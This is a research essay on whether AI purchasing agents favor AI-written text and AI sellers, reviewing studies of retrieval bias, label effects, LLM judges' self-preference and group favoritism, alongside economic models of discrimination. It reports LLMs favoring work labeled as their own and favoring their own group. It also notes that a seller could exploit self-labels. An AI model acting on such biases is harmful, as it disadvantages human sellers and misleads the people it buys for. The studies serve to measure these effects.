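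Search systems allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can have an LLM reword a passage while keeping its meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews evidence that search systems based on neural networks rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Other researchers have found the same preference for AI-generated images and videos. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), older systems that match keywords don't consistently favor either kind of text.

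*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to training. Developers train search systems on examples of passages that do and don't answer a query. If the useful passages also tend to share superficial features, the system learns to treat those features as signs of relevance, and AI text has more of them. In the choice rule, this is a *b* that comes from a false belief. A search system doesn't buy anything, but an AI buyer that uses one to find sellers may see the AI-written offers first.

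### What a decisive test needs

Almost all these controls depend on a reader's judgment of the text, whether the reader is a participant paid by the hour, an AI grader or a fellow reviewer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) observes that earlier tests of LLM screeners' accuracy compared their choices with human ratings or employers' past hiring decisions. Both benchmarks carry over any mistakes that recruiters make.

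Peer review has the same problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that, when one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, human reviewers score the accepted one higher about 82 percent of the time and AI reviewers 71 percent. But conferences base their decisions largely on the human reviews, so human scores should predict those decisions better even if AI scores were a better measure of scientific quality.

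A decisive test needs an outcome that people can observe without relying on the text. For applicants, this could be later job performance; for products, the return rate; and for translations, the number of errors readers find without knowing who did the work.

Suppose an employer's software predicts job performance on a scale of 100 and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. If it wrongly adds 5 points to every AI-written résumé, an applicant with one can make the shortlist while deserving only a 65. Among applicants who barely make the shortlist, those with AI-written résumés will then perform about 5 points worse on the job than those who wrote their own. If AI writing instead helps the software detect real strengths, the two groups should perform equally well.

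Unless researchers decide at random who gets AI help, they have to focus the comparison on applicants near the cutoff. If the best applicants also use AI the most, AI users could perform better on average even though the software is biased in their favor. The employer would also have to give a trial to some applicants the software rejected, to learn how well they perform. Whoever measures performance shouldn't see the résumés.

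*Better Together* (Aka, 2025) already uses part of this design. It reports two field experiments at a recruitment platform, in which some candidates were shortlisted based on an AI-conducted interview and others on their résumés alone. The final interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Candidates shortlisted with the AI interview passed the final interview 17.5 percentage points more often in one experiment and 20 points more often in the other. The margins of error were wide, and the second result could be due to chance.

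Aka's experiments tested whether extra information improves a shortlist, not whether AI-written text gets an undeserved advantage. The final interview is also subjective, though the interviewers' opinions can't have depended on how a candidate reached them. A platform like this could give a random half of its applicants an LLM to polish their résumés, have another LLM choose the shortlist, and follow applicants near the cutoff through the blind interview and their first year of work.

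## Do AI systems respond to style, labels or beliefs about the counterpart?

In most experiments so far, the AI buyer read a text without being told who wrote it. A real buyer often has more information. The publisher's software may see that one offer comes from a freelance translator and the other from an AI company, and it may expect different things from them.

How far the bias could spread depends on whether style, labels or beliefs about the counterpart trigger it, because a writing assistant can change the style of a pitch but not the fact that the seller is human. The evidence so far points mainly to style. LLMs tend to favor AI style in unlabeled sales texts, but they usually rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-written.

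### The same passage under two names

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 retell the story in the same 30 styles, which included Cockney and science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 LLMs chose the version that better matched each style. The comparisons had no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels that presented GPT-4's passage as the human one. In a second study, each of 14 LLMs judged passages written by all 14.

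| Who chose | AI passage chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Pull of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 LLMs | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 LLMs, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The last column is the difference between the previous two. The passages were the same in both columns, so only the labels can explain the difference. All 13 LLMs in the first study favored passages labeled as human-written, each more strongly than people did on average. In the second study, the LLMs chose the AI passage slightly more than half the time without labels, but 40 percent of the time with correct labels.

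The original labels compared a famous author with GPT-4, so the LLMs might have been reacting to the author's prestige. Haverals and Martin got similar results when they repeated the test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again when they compared "an award-winning AI" with an ordinary human.

The label affected judgments even in an exercise with a rule that anyone can check, a ban on the letter *e*. Queneau's English translator never broke the rule, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. LLMs still chose GPT-4's passage 64 percent of the time when it had the human label, compared with 29 percent when it had the AI label. People chose it less often with the human label (18 percent) than with the AI label (39 percent). Each condition had only a few dozen judgments, but the results suggest that the LLMs applied the rule less strictly when a passage had the human label.

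*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) found an effect in the same direction with four LLMs and three children's stories in Italian, all written by ChatGPT. The LLMs rated the stories lower when the prompt named an AI as the author than when it named a human or a human working with an AI. If this carries over to sales, a seller who admits to using AI help may avoid most of the penalty for AI authorship.

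Haverals and Martin think that LLMs absorbed this attitude from human writing. People do have it. In a field experiment by Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, people who were shown answers to popular questions tended to prefer the AI ones, but much less so when they knew the source.

These findings don't show that a label would cancel the preference for AI-written product ads. The LLMs in the first study had no initial preference for GPT-4's passages, whereas the LLMs that Laurito and colleagues tested strongly preferred GPT-4's unlabeled product ads.

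### Labels outside literature

Labels may matter more in literature than elsewhere, because readers often care who wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the flawed comments 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings under every label.

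Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer models with a subtler cue, the filename. He asked three LLMs to score four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with neutral filenames or filenames naming Sergey, AI names lowered the score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a second study of 90 LLM-written texts, all three models scored texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with human names.

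Some texts showed larger differences than these averages, and in opposite directions. Sonnet scored an article about chess 0.19 points higher under AI names and a teaching assignment 0.15 points lower. An AI buyer could therefore favor AI sellers in one product category and human sellers in another, and an audit that averaged over categories might find no bias.

A label effect of 0.1 points is also a substantial advantage between two nearly equal offers, because Sol's scores for the same file mostly stayed within 0.3 points of their average. By a rough calculation, if Sol scored two identical texts once each, the one with the human name would score higher about two times in three, leaving out ties.

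Telling an LLM judge that work is its own does raise the rating it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs rate sets of 20 story ingredients. LLMs had picked the ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize. Sets scored about 4.9 out of 7 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and 4.5 when it attributed them to "another language model". All ten judges favored the sets labeled as their own, and the true source made no difference. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers had allowed for quality.

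A seller might try to exploit this by claiming to run on the same model as the buyer. Naming the brand would probably help less than using the words "your own". In Popov's second study, Gemini scored its own texts 0.16 points higher when they were labeled with its own brand instead of a rival brand, and the other two models' scores for their own texts barely rose.

### Favoring one's own group

Labels on a text describe the work. An AI buyer might also respond to whether its counterpart is an AI or a human, even if it learns nothing about the work.

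Psychologists study group bias by dividing people into arbitrary groups and asking them to share out points, and people tend to favor their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran this experiment with 64 LLM agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. The options at either end strongly favored one recipient, and those in the middle were neutral. Agents chose options near the middle when both recipients belonged to the same group, but shifted toward favoring their own group's member when the recipients came from different groups. This shift appeared in all three versions of the task, which varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

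When the researchers then described the other group as entirely human, the favoritism disappeared and the agents went back to options near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLMs learn group favoritism from human writing, but also learn a norm about how to treat people that limits this favoritism. The norm only works if the agent believes it is dealing with a person. When the researchers gave agents reason to doubt this, the favoritism could return.

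Agents that doubted their counterpart was human went back to favoring their own group over an outside one, as they had with other AI agents. This isn't a preference for AI over humans. A translator whom the publisher's software mistook for an AI would be at a disadvantage against insiders, but so would an outside AI company. Still, sellers who write with AI or send an agent to negotiate are easier to mistake for AI, and could lose whatever protection the norm gives them. The experiment involved no real people or money.

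Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a similar exception for humans when they tested whose answers LLMs accept. Twelve LLMs answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. When the prompt didn't identify the participants, the LLMs adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the LLMs adopted it |
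|---|---|
| Unidentified participants | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| An arbitrary other group | 4.2% |

The LLMs followed AI assistants significantly more often than unidentified participants. They followed humans slightly less often than unidentified participants, but this difference could be due to chance. Belonging to an arbitrary other group, by contrast, cut a participant's influence by two thirds. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why humans did not lose as much influence. Training may teach LLMs to defer to people, or the LLMs may have assumed that unidentified participants were human.

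This is some of the clearest evidence that being identified as an AI can be an advantage in itself. A shopping agent that reads recommendations might give more weight to those from other AI agents than to those from human customers. But the effect is a few percentage points, and it is on whom an LLM believes rather than whom it buys from. The effect also shrank when the LLMs reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed unidentified participants only 6.7 percent of the time, and whether the majority was AI or human no longer made a significant difference.

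### Expecting less of people

An AI buyer may also treat people and AI systems differently because it expects them to behave differently. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested this with a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they work that out too, it is 15. This reasoning ends at 0, which is a good guess only if the other players reason that far as well. In experiments, people most often guess between about 22 and 33, so someone playing against ordinary people should guess between about 15 and 22.

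Kim asked 28 LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play a guessing game against humans, against other AI models and against AI models like themselves, 50 times each. There were no actual opponents, and only the description in the prompt changed. Across 21 of the LLMs, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The remaining seven, mostly older or smaller models, made no clear distinction or showed irregular patterns.

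Kim interprets this as a sign of self-awareness and as evidence that LLMs consider themselves more rational than humans. But the LLMs' expectation that people would reason fewer steps ahead is enough to explain the guesses, and that expectation isn't favoritism. A guess of 20 doesn't reward AI players or punish human ones, and an LLM that strongly preferred people would have to make the same guess to win. The expectation is also roughly correct.

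People could still lose deals through statistical discrimination based on a similar belief. Suppose the publisher's software predicts that human translators will misread the contract in 10 percent of jobs and AI suppliers in 4 percent, and each mistake costs 50 dollars. The software will then treat a human offer as 3 dollars more expensive than an AI offer at the same price. As with beliefs about quality, those 3 dollars count as bias only if the prediction is wrong.

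A buyer that expects people to haggle badly could also prefer to deal with them. The translator would then get the job but receive a smaller share of the gains.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested beliefs about ability more directly in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In 2024 they asked eight LLMs how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. On average, every LLM gave the human a higher trust rating. The LLMs rated the algorithm even lower when the researchers called it an "LLM agent".

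The same LLMs, which had expressed more trust in people than in algorithms, then had to bet an imaginary 100 dollars on either a human or an algorithm. They saw ten past predictions from each, with one right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, but the LLMs bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and about 70 percent of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. They often bet on the algorithm even when the human had the better record.

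In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer LLMs. These were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining lean toward algorithms could be due to chance. Unlike the earlier models, they also rated their trust in the algorithm above their trust in the human more often than the reverse. An LLM's stated trust in people is therefore a poor guide to its choices, and both seem to change from one generation of models to the next.

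### How people treat AI counterparts

When the buyer is a person, the bias tends to be against AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds, with a cash bonus that depended on the result. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 participants were people, so no opponent had an AI's bargaining style.

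In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned £0.73 per round and players labeled human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18 percent. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Final deals included players labeled AI in 83.5 percent of rounds and players labeled human in 88.2 percent. But about 70 percent of the earnings gap came from the smaller payoffs that players labeled AI received when they were included.

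The gap was about as large when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a human. A freelance translator who uses an AI agent to avoid an AI buyer's bias may therefore get a worse deal from a human buyer. In the bargaining formula, using the agent could lower the translator's share θ even if the agent negotiates as well as the translator would.

According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), research by Dvorak and colleagues also found that people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew their opponent was an LLM. But they were willing to let an LLM make their own decisions when the other side wouldn't find out.

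Conversation may remove this penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. One chat before the game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. People who could chat with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

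Anwar and Georgalos didn't test pairs of people without chat, so their experiment can't show that chat closed a gap between cooperation with people and cooperation with machines. That conclusion depends on earlier studies in which people cooperated less with machines. GPT-5.2 was also an unusually good partner, cooperating at the start of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defecting first. An agent whose owner wants the highest possible price may not earn the same trust. In the group-bargaining experiment, players moved around a grid of possible splits instead of exchanging messages. Buyers and sellers usually do exchange messages, so an agent in an ordinary sale may face a smaller penalty than the 18 percent found there.

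### What an AI buyer would see in a real market

Style is the only cue that every written offer carries, since some offers don't reveal whether they come from a person or an AI. Employers and publishers usually find out who will do the work, but someone buying a phone cover may never learn whether a person or an AI agent runs the shop. An agent that uses a technical channel built for agents reveals that it is an AI, and could also reveal which model it runs on. An AI buyer could then favor its own model family without being biased for or against humans.

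Popov notes that, since 2026, EU law has required LLM output to carry a label that other software can read. The label shows that text came from an AI, but not whether the seller is one. A translator's pitch would carry the label if an LLM had polished it, while an AI company's pitch would not if a human copywriter had written it.

Suppose, using invented amounts, that the publisher's software adds 5 dollars to its valuation of a pitch in AI style and subtracts 3 if the seller is identified as an AI. An AI company with an AI-written pitch is then 2 dollars ahead of a translator who writes without help. A translator with an AI-written pitch is 5 dollars ahead, which is 3 more than the AI company. If the software instead subtracts the 3 dollars for text marked as AI-written, the translator with the AI-written pitch also drops to 2. Nobody has shown that the two effects add up this way, but the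 combination of AI style and a human label also did best in Haverals and Martin's experiment, where LLMs chose AI passages most often when they were labeled as human.

Current LLMs can often recognize AI text without a label, so they might also come to discount text written in that style, as they do literature labeled as AI-written. Any of these cues would hurt an established seller less than a newcomer, because buyers can learn more from a seller's ratings and past deals than from a label, and newcomers have neither.

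There seem to be no studies in which AI buyers choose, for real stakes, between sellers identified as human and sellers identified as AI. In the closest experiment, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026, *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*) had 21 LLMs act as managers who assign projects to a human or an AI worker. The LLMs had information on each worker's likely accuracy and on how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work.

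Most of the 21 LLMs gave up some accuracy to let the human do enjoyable work or avoid unpleasant work. On low-stakes projects, 17 gave the human's enjoyment more weight than human participants did. On high-stakes projects, 19 gave accuracy more weight than people did, and three always chose the more accurate worker. So telling an LLM that a worker is human can help that worker, at least when the prompt gives a reason to favor them and little depends on the result.

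The projects were imaginary, so no jobs were at stake. The prompts also described the human's feelings about the work, information a purchasing system would rarely have. To test whether LLMs prefer one worker based on identity alone, researchers could leave out the enjoyment scores, make the two workers equal in accuracy and price, and have the LLMs assign paid work.

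## Would competition remove the bias or entrench it?

A firm whose AI buyer is unbiased can get the same work for less than a rival whose AI buyer is biased. Competition might therefore correct a preference that looks strong in an experiment. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how well competition corrects bias in human buyers.

### Becker's argument

Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that any group that discriminates in the marketplace lowers its own real income as well as the minority's. In his model, as restated in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan, 2007), an employer with a prejudice worth *d* dollars treats black workers as if they cost *d* dollars more than they do, so black workers end up working for the least prejudiced employers.

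If unprejudiced employers have enough jobs for all black workers, black and white workers earn the same, however prejudiced other employers are. If not, some black workers have to work for prejudiced employers, who hire them only at lower pay. The pay gap then equals the *d* of the most prejudiced employer they need, the "marginal discriminator". Employers with a higher *d* don't affect the gap, because black workers already avoid them. But the gap widens if there are more black workers, because some then have to work for those employers.

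Even this gap might not last. Employers who hire underpaid workers make more profit than those who avoid them. According to the encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, the extra profit raises demand for these workers until they earn what they produce. The economist Kenneth Arrow reasoned that unprejudiced firms would eventually drive out prejudiced ones, and remarked that the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain."

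Charles and Guryan tested the model by comparing white people's prejudice in different American states with the pay gap between black and white men in full-time work, adjusted for education and experience. They measured prejudice using answers given between 1972 and 2004 to the General Social Survey, a national survey with questions such as whether the respondent would vote for a black president. They used the black share of the labor force to approximate the marginal discriminator. In a state where 10 percent of workers were black, they took the white person at the 10th percentile of prejudice, counting from the least prejudiced.

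Where this person was more prejudiced, black men earned relatively less. A one-standard-deviation increase in that prejudice was associated with wages about 3 percent lower, which is 23 percent of the average gap. Average prejudice had no statistically significant relation to the gap. When Charles and Guryan compared the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of prejudice, only the 10th mattered. The gap was also wider in states where more of the workers were black. *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008), the published version of the study, attributes a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

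States differ in many ways besides prejudice, but the results held after adjustments for test scores and within the South alone. The model explains changes over time less well. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, point out that measured prejudice fell fairly steadily over the decades while the wage gap did not.

If Becker's model also holds for AI buyers, how much people lose will depend mainly on how much of the market the least biased buyers control. The buyers' average bias in an experiment would therefore be a poor predictor of that loss.

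### A market of 100 jobs

Suppose a market has 100 equal jobs, 60 human sellers and 40 AI sellers, and each seller can do one job. The work is equally good whoever does it, dealing costs are equal, and the price is 60 dollars. Human buyers have no bias, and AI buyers have a bias *b* of 5 dollars.

As long as AI buyers control no more than 40 of the jobs, AI sellers can fill all of those jobs. Human buyers control the other 60 or more, which is enough for all 60 people, who sell at 60 dollars and lose nothing.

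If AI buyers control 70 jobs, human buyers have only 30, so 30 of the 60 people must sell to AI buyers, who choose a person only if the price is 55 dollars or less. The other 30 can't keep charging human buyers 60 dollars, because the people selling at 55 would undercut them. The price of human work falls to 55 dollars across the market. The 60 people lose 300 dollars in total, half of it on sales to buyers with no bias.

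How much people lose depends on the least biased buyers. Suppose AI buyers with a bias of 1 dollar offer 30 of the 70 jobs, and AI buyers with a bias of 20 dollars offer the other 40. The average bias is about 12 dollars, but the human price falls only to 59 dollars. People sell to the human buyers and the slightly biased AI buyers, and AI sellers do the 40 jobs for the more biased buyers.

In another case, all AI buyers again have a bias of 5, AI supply can expand freely at 60 dollars, and people can't lower their prices, perhaps because of a minimum wage or a platform's fixed fee. AI buyers then take all 70 jobs to AI sellers. Even if every human buyer chooses a person, only 30 of the 60 people sell. The other 30 lose 60 dollars each, minus whatever they can earn elsewhere.

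| Jobs AI buyers control | AI supply | Human prices | People who sell | Price they get | People's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 40 sellers at $60 | Flexible | 60 | $60 | $0 |
| 70 | 40 sellers at $60 | Flexible | 60 | $55 | $300 |
| 70 | Unlimited at $60 | Flexible | 60 | $55 | $300 |
| 70 | Unlimited at $60 | Stuck at $60 | 30 | $60 | $1,800 |
| 70 | Unlimited at $40 | Flexible | 60 | $35 | $1,500 |

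Bias shuts people out of work only when there are enough AI sellers to do the work and people cannot lower their prices. If people can cut their prices to 55, they all sell, however many AI sellers there are. If they cannot cut their prices but there are only 40 AI sellers, AI buyers still need people for the remaining 30 jobs.

With flexible prices, bias costs a person at most *b* per job, but the loss from replacement grows as the AI price falls. In the last row of the table, AI can do the work for 40 dollars. Replacement costs each person 20 dollars and bias costs 5, so replacement accounts for 1,200 dollars of the total loss of 1,500 dollars. That row assumes people are still willing to work for 35 dollars, and anyone who isn't loses the job.

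### Would firms correct it?

When biased AI buyers control 70 jobs, a firm whose software pays an AI seller 60 dollars could have hired a person for 55. If firms with 30 of those jobs removed the bias, biased buyers would control only 40 jobs, and the human price would return to 60 dollars. The remaining firms would then have no reason to remove their bias, because it would no longer cost them anything. So competition can protect people without removing the bias everywhere.

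Prejudiced employers may have reasons to keep discriminating that don't apply to a firm with a biased AI buyer. Charles and Guryan argue that an employer who shuts down to escape the cost of prejudice must find a job elsewhere, perhaps alongside black colleagues, and may prefer to stay open and earn less. They also describe Matthew Goldberg's model, in which employers favor white workers rather than dislike black ones. This favoritism can last because owners enjoy it enough to accept lower profits. An AI buyer's bias toward AI has a similar form, because the buyer adds a bonus to AI offers. But a publisher doesn't enjoy overpaying an AI company, so it should want to remove the bias once it knows about it.

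A publisher may never know that its software is biased, because it sees only the software's recommendation and has little to compare it with. In Anthropic's staff market, people with weaker agents got worse prices without seeming to notice. Competition could still remove the bias without anyone understanding why, since firms that happened to have less biased software would have lower costs and could expand.

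That requires some AI buyers to be less biased than others. In Becker's model, black workers can find less prejudiced employers because employers' prejudices vary. If all the AI buyers in a market run on the same LLM, they probably share the same bias, and no firm gains an advantage. Hadfield and Koh point out that when AI agents shop for people in large markets, the agents' mistakes don't distort prices if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A bias toward AI sellers doesn't average out, and buyers that run on the same LLM don't make independent mistakes. Using different LLMs may not help much, since all five that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred GPT-4's product ads to human ones.

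A shared LLM could also make the bias easy to remove, because one update would reach every buyer. But the developer's customers might not benefit from removing it. Take the market where firms' AI buyers control 70 jobs and AI sellers will do any number of jobs for 60 dollars each. Without the bias, the firms pay 60 dollars for every job, or 4,200 dollars in total. With it, they pay AI sellers 60 dollars each for 40 jobs and people 55 dollars each for the other 30, or 4,050 dollars. Any one firm could save money by dropping the bias, but together they save 150 dollars by keeping it, because it pushes down the price people can charge.

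Becker's claim that discriminators lower their own incomes therefore doesn't hold in this small example. Hadfield and Koh cite similar results from a model by Dai and Koh, in which AI agents' distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

### When finding a buyer takes effort

In Becker's market, sellers can find the least biased buyers without effort. If searching takes time or money, people can lose more than *b*, and even unbiased buyers can take advantage of them.

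Lang and Lehmann describe a model by the economist Dan Black in which some employers refuse to hire black workers and workers meet employers at random. A black worker who turns down an offer may face several refusals before getting another. Unprejudiced employers can therefore pay black workers less. With the numbers Lang and Lehmann tried, a 10 percent pay gap arises when only 10 percent of firms refuse to hire black workers.

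Lang and Lehmann doubt that Black's model explains the American labor market. They consider it unrealistic that at least a quarter of jobs are at firms that refuse to hire black men, which the model would require to account for how much longer black men stay unemployed than white men. A share that large is easier to imagine with AI buyers, because a few LLMs could make the choices in most of a market. But in the long run Black's model has the same weakness as Becker's, because firms that discriminate earn less and unprejudiced newcomers could replace them.

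In a model by Åsa Rosén, discrimination can arise without any prejudice. Workers know how well they would do a particular job, but employers find out only after choosing whom to negotiate with. If employers usually choose white applicants, black applicants have to apply for jobs that suit them less well. Employers then have good reason to expect the white applicant to be the better match. Equal treatment is possible but unstable, because once some employers slightly favor one group, the others benefit from doing the same. Human translators whom AI buyers rarely chose might similarly start bidding for medical manuals they barely understood, which would give the buyers a sound reason to avoid them.

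*Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers* (Lang, Manove and Dickens, 2012) models employers who advertise a fixed wage. Each worker applies for one job, and the employer hires the most qualified applicant but can choose freely between equals, so even a tiny preference for white workers decides every tie. Black workers therefore do better to apply where white workers don't, and some employers offer low wages that attract only Black workers. Total output and the wages of both groups are lower than they would be without discrimination.

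Lang and Lehmann say that in the simplest version of the model, the low wage equals the high wage multiplied by a white applicant's chance of getting the high-wage job. If AI sellers won 90 percent of the 60-dollar jobs they bid for, people would end up in jobs that pay 54 dollars, losing 6 dollars because of a bias that might be worth a cent. This is an important exception to the limit on losses from bias, because a person can't make up for a one-cent bias by asking for a cent less when the buyer fixes the price.

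The result depends on workers applying for one job at a time. Lang and Lehmann note that if workers could apply for several, an employer might prefer black applicants because they would be more likely to accept an offer. AI agents could let people easily bid for many jobs, and Hadfield and Koh expect lower search costs to strengthen competition.

But AI sellers could also bid for every job, leaving none where people compete only with one another. Lang and Lehmann conclude from these models that disfavored workers tend to earn less if they can find separate jobs, and to be unemployed more if they can't. Widespread AI bidding might therefore leave people unemployed who would otherwise have worked for less pay.

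### Beliefs that make themselves true

Competition also fails to correct a belief that has become accurate. In a model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers decide whether to train, and employers see only an imperfect sign of who has trained. Employers who expect few members of a group to train demand stronger evidence from them. Training then benefits those workers less often, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief accurate.

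Lang and Lehmann give an example in which employers see a low, medium or high test result.

| Worker | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Untrained | 70% | 20% | 10% |

If employers think well of a group, they give the better job to anyone with a medium or high result. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting it from 30 to 90 percent. If they think poorly of the group, they require a high result, and training raises the chance only from 10 to 50 percent. Some workers will train for a gain of 60 percentage points but not for 40. An employer who relaxed the standard for the group held to the higher one would hire too many untrained people and lose money, so competition gives no employer a reason to change.

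Roland Fryer, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found this pattern in a classroom experiment. For the first ten rounds, training usually cost "purple" workers more than others. For the next fifty, it cost everyone the same, but purple workers still trained less and employers still hired them less often.

If an AI buyer's mistaken belief about people discouraged them from learning to translate technical manuals, correcting the software later wouldn't bring back the missing skills. But low expectations don't always discourage people. Lang and Lehmann point out that when two groups really differ, members of the weaker one may train more to stand out. They also say economists have barely tested the theory outside experiments.

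### When AI is cheaper to deal with

If dealing with a person really costs 5 dollars more, people again have to charge 55 dollars, but this time a rival can't profit by hiring them, because 55 plus 5 is 60. A firm that ignored the difference and paid people 60 would lose 5 dollars on every job. Competition therefore rewards a preference for AI counterparts when that preference actually saves money.

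In an extreme version of this problem, advanced AI wouldn't trade with people at all. Skeptics sometimes predict this by analogy, since people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects, or checking inside walls for rot. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

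Grace says people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what they want done or what they would pay. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a commitment they made five minutes earlier. In the choice rule, ants offer good value at a low price, but the dealing cost *t* is prohibitive.

Grace concludes that the comparison with AI fails because AI systems can talk to people. Trade also doesn't require each side to understand everything the other does. People and ants would both gain even if people could communicate only one offer to the ants, a plate of honey in exchange for leaving the house.

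This is a good answer to the claim that people and AI couldn't communicate well enough to trade. But dealing costs can matter even when communication works well, especially if the work itself is cheap. Grace also accepts that the comparison is too favorable to people in one respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can.

### Models in which people and AI stop trading

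Two theoretical studies from 2026 suggest that people and AI could end up trading separately even without bias or dealing costs. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed amount of money circulating among agents, which can be people, AI systems or whole countries. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own work and on other agents' work, and chooses those fractions to get the most benefit per period in the long run. Each dollar buys a fixed amount of benefit, which depends on the buyer and the seller.

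What an agent spends on its own work stays with it. What it spends on others comes back only if they buy from it. With two agents, let *p* be the fraction of its money that the first spends on the second, and *q* the fraction that the second spends on the first. Money settles where the flows in both directions are equal, so

first agent's share of the money = *q* / (*p* + *q*)

Suppose the second agent spends everything on the first, so *q* = 1. The first agent ends up with all the money if it buys nothing in return, and half if it spends everything on the second agent. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if it gives the first agent at least twice as much benefit per dollar as doing the work itself. If its own work gives 10 units of benefit per dollar and the second agent's gives 15, the first agent gets 10 units per period by keeping to itself and 7.5 by trading. Even when trade would more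 than double the benefit for both agents, they may still not trade, because neither gains by buying from an agent that never buys back.

Cai and colleagues then consider two people and two AI agents, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents buy nothing from people, because they get more from each other or from their own work. People then stop buying from the AI agents, because the money they spend on them never returns. The two groups trade separately, and people gain nothing from AI, however capable it is.

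This result doesn't require bias, but a bias could have the same effect. If AI agents mistakenly valued every AI seller above every human one, they would also stop buying from people. In both cases, as in the market of 100 jobs, people lose sales because their prices can't fall, since the model fixes the benefit per dollar. In an ordinary market, people who sold nothing to AI could lower their prices until AI gained by buying from them, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts.

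The model also assumes that people care only about the long run. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much patience this takes. Two people and an AI agent share a single unit of money. The first person gets 100 units of benefit from buying from the AI agent, but only 5 from the second person. The second person gets 80 from the AI agent and 100 from the first. The AI agent gets 1,000 each period by doing its own work and 30 by hiring a person, so it never spends the money on people.

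If the first person buys from the AI agent, the benefit is 100 once and nothing afterward. If the two people keep buying from each other, the first person gets 5 every second period. Let γ be the weight a person puts on a benefit one period later, compared with the same benefit now. The total value of trading with the other person is

5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − γ²)

The total exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. At 0.97, it is about 85, so the first person buys from the AI agent, and neither person ever has money again.

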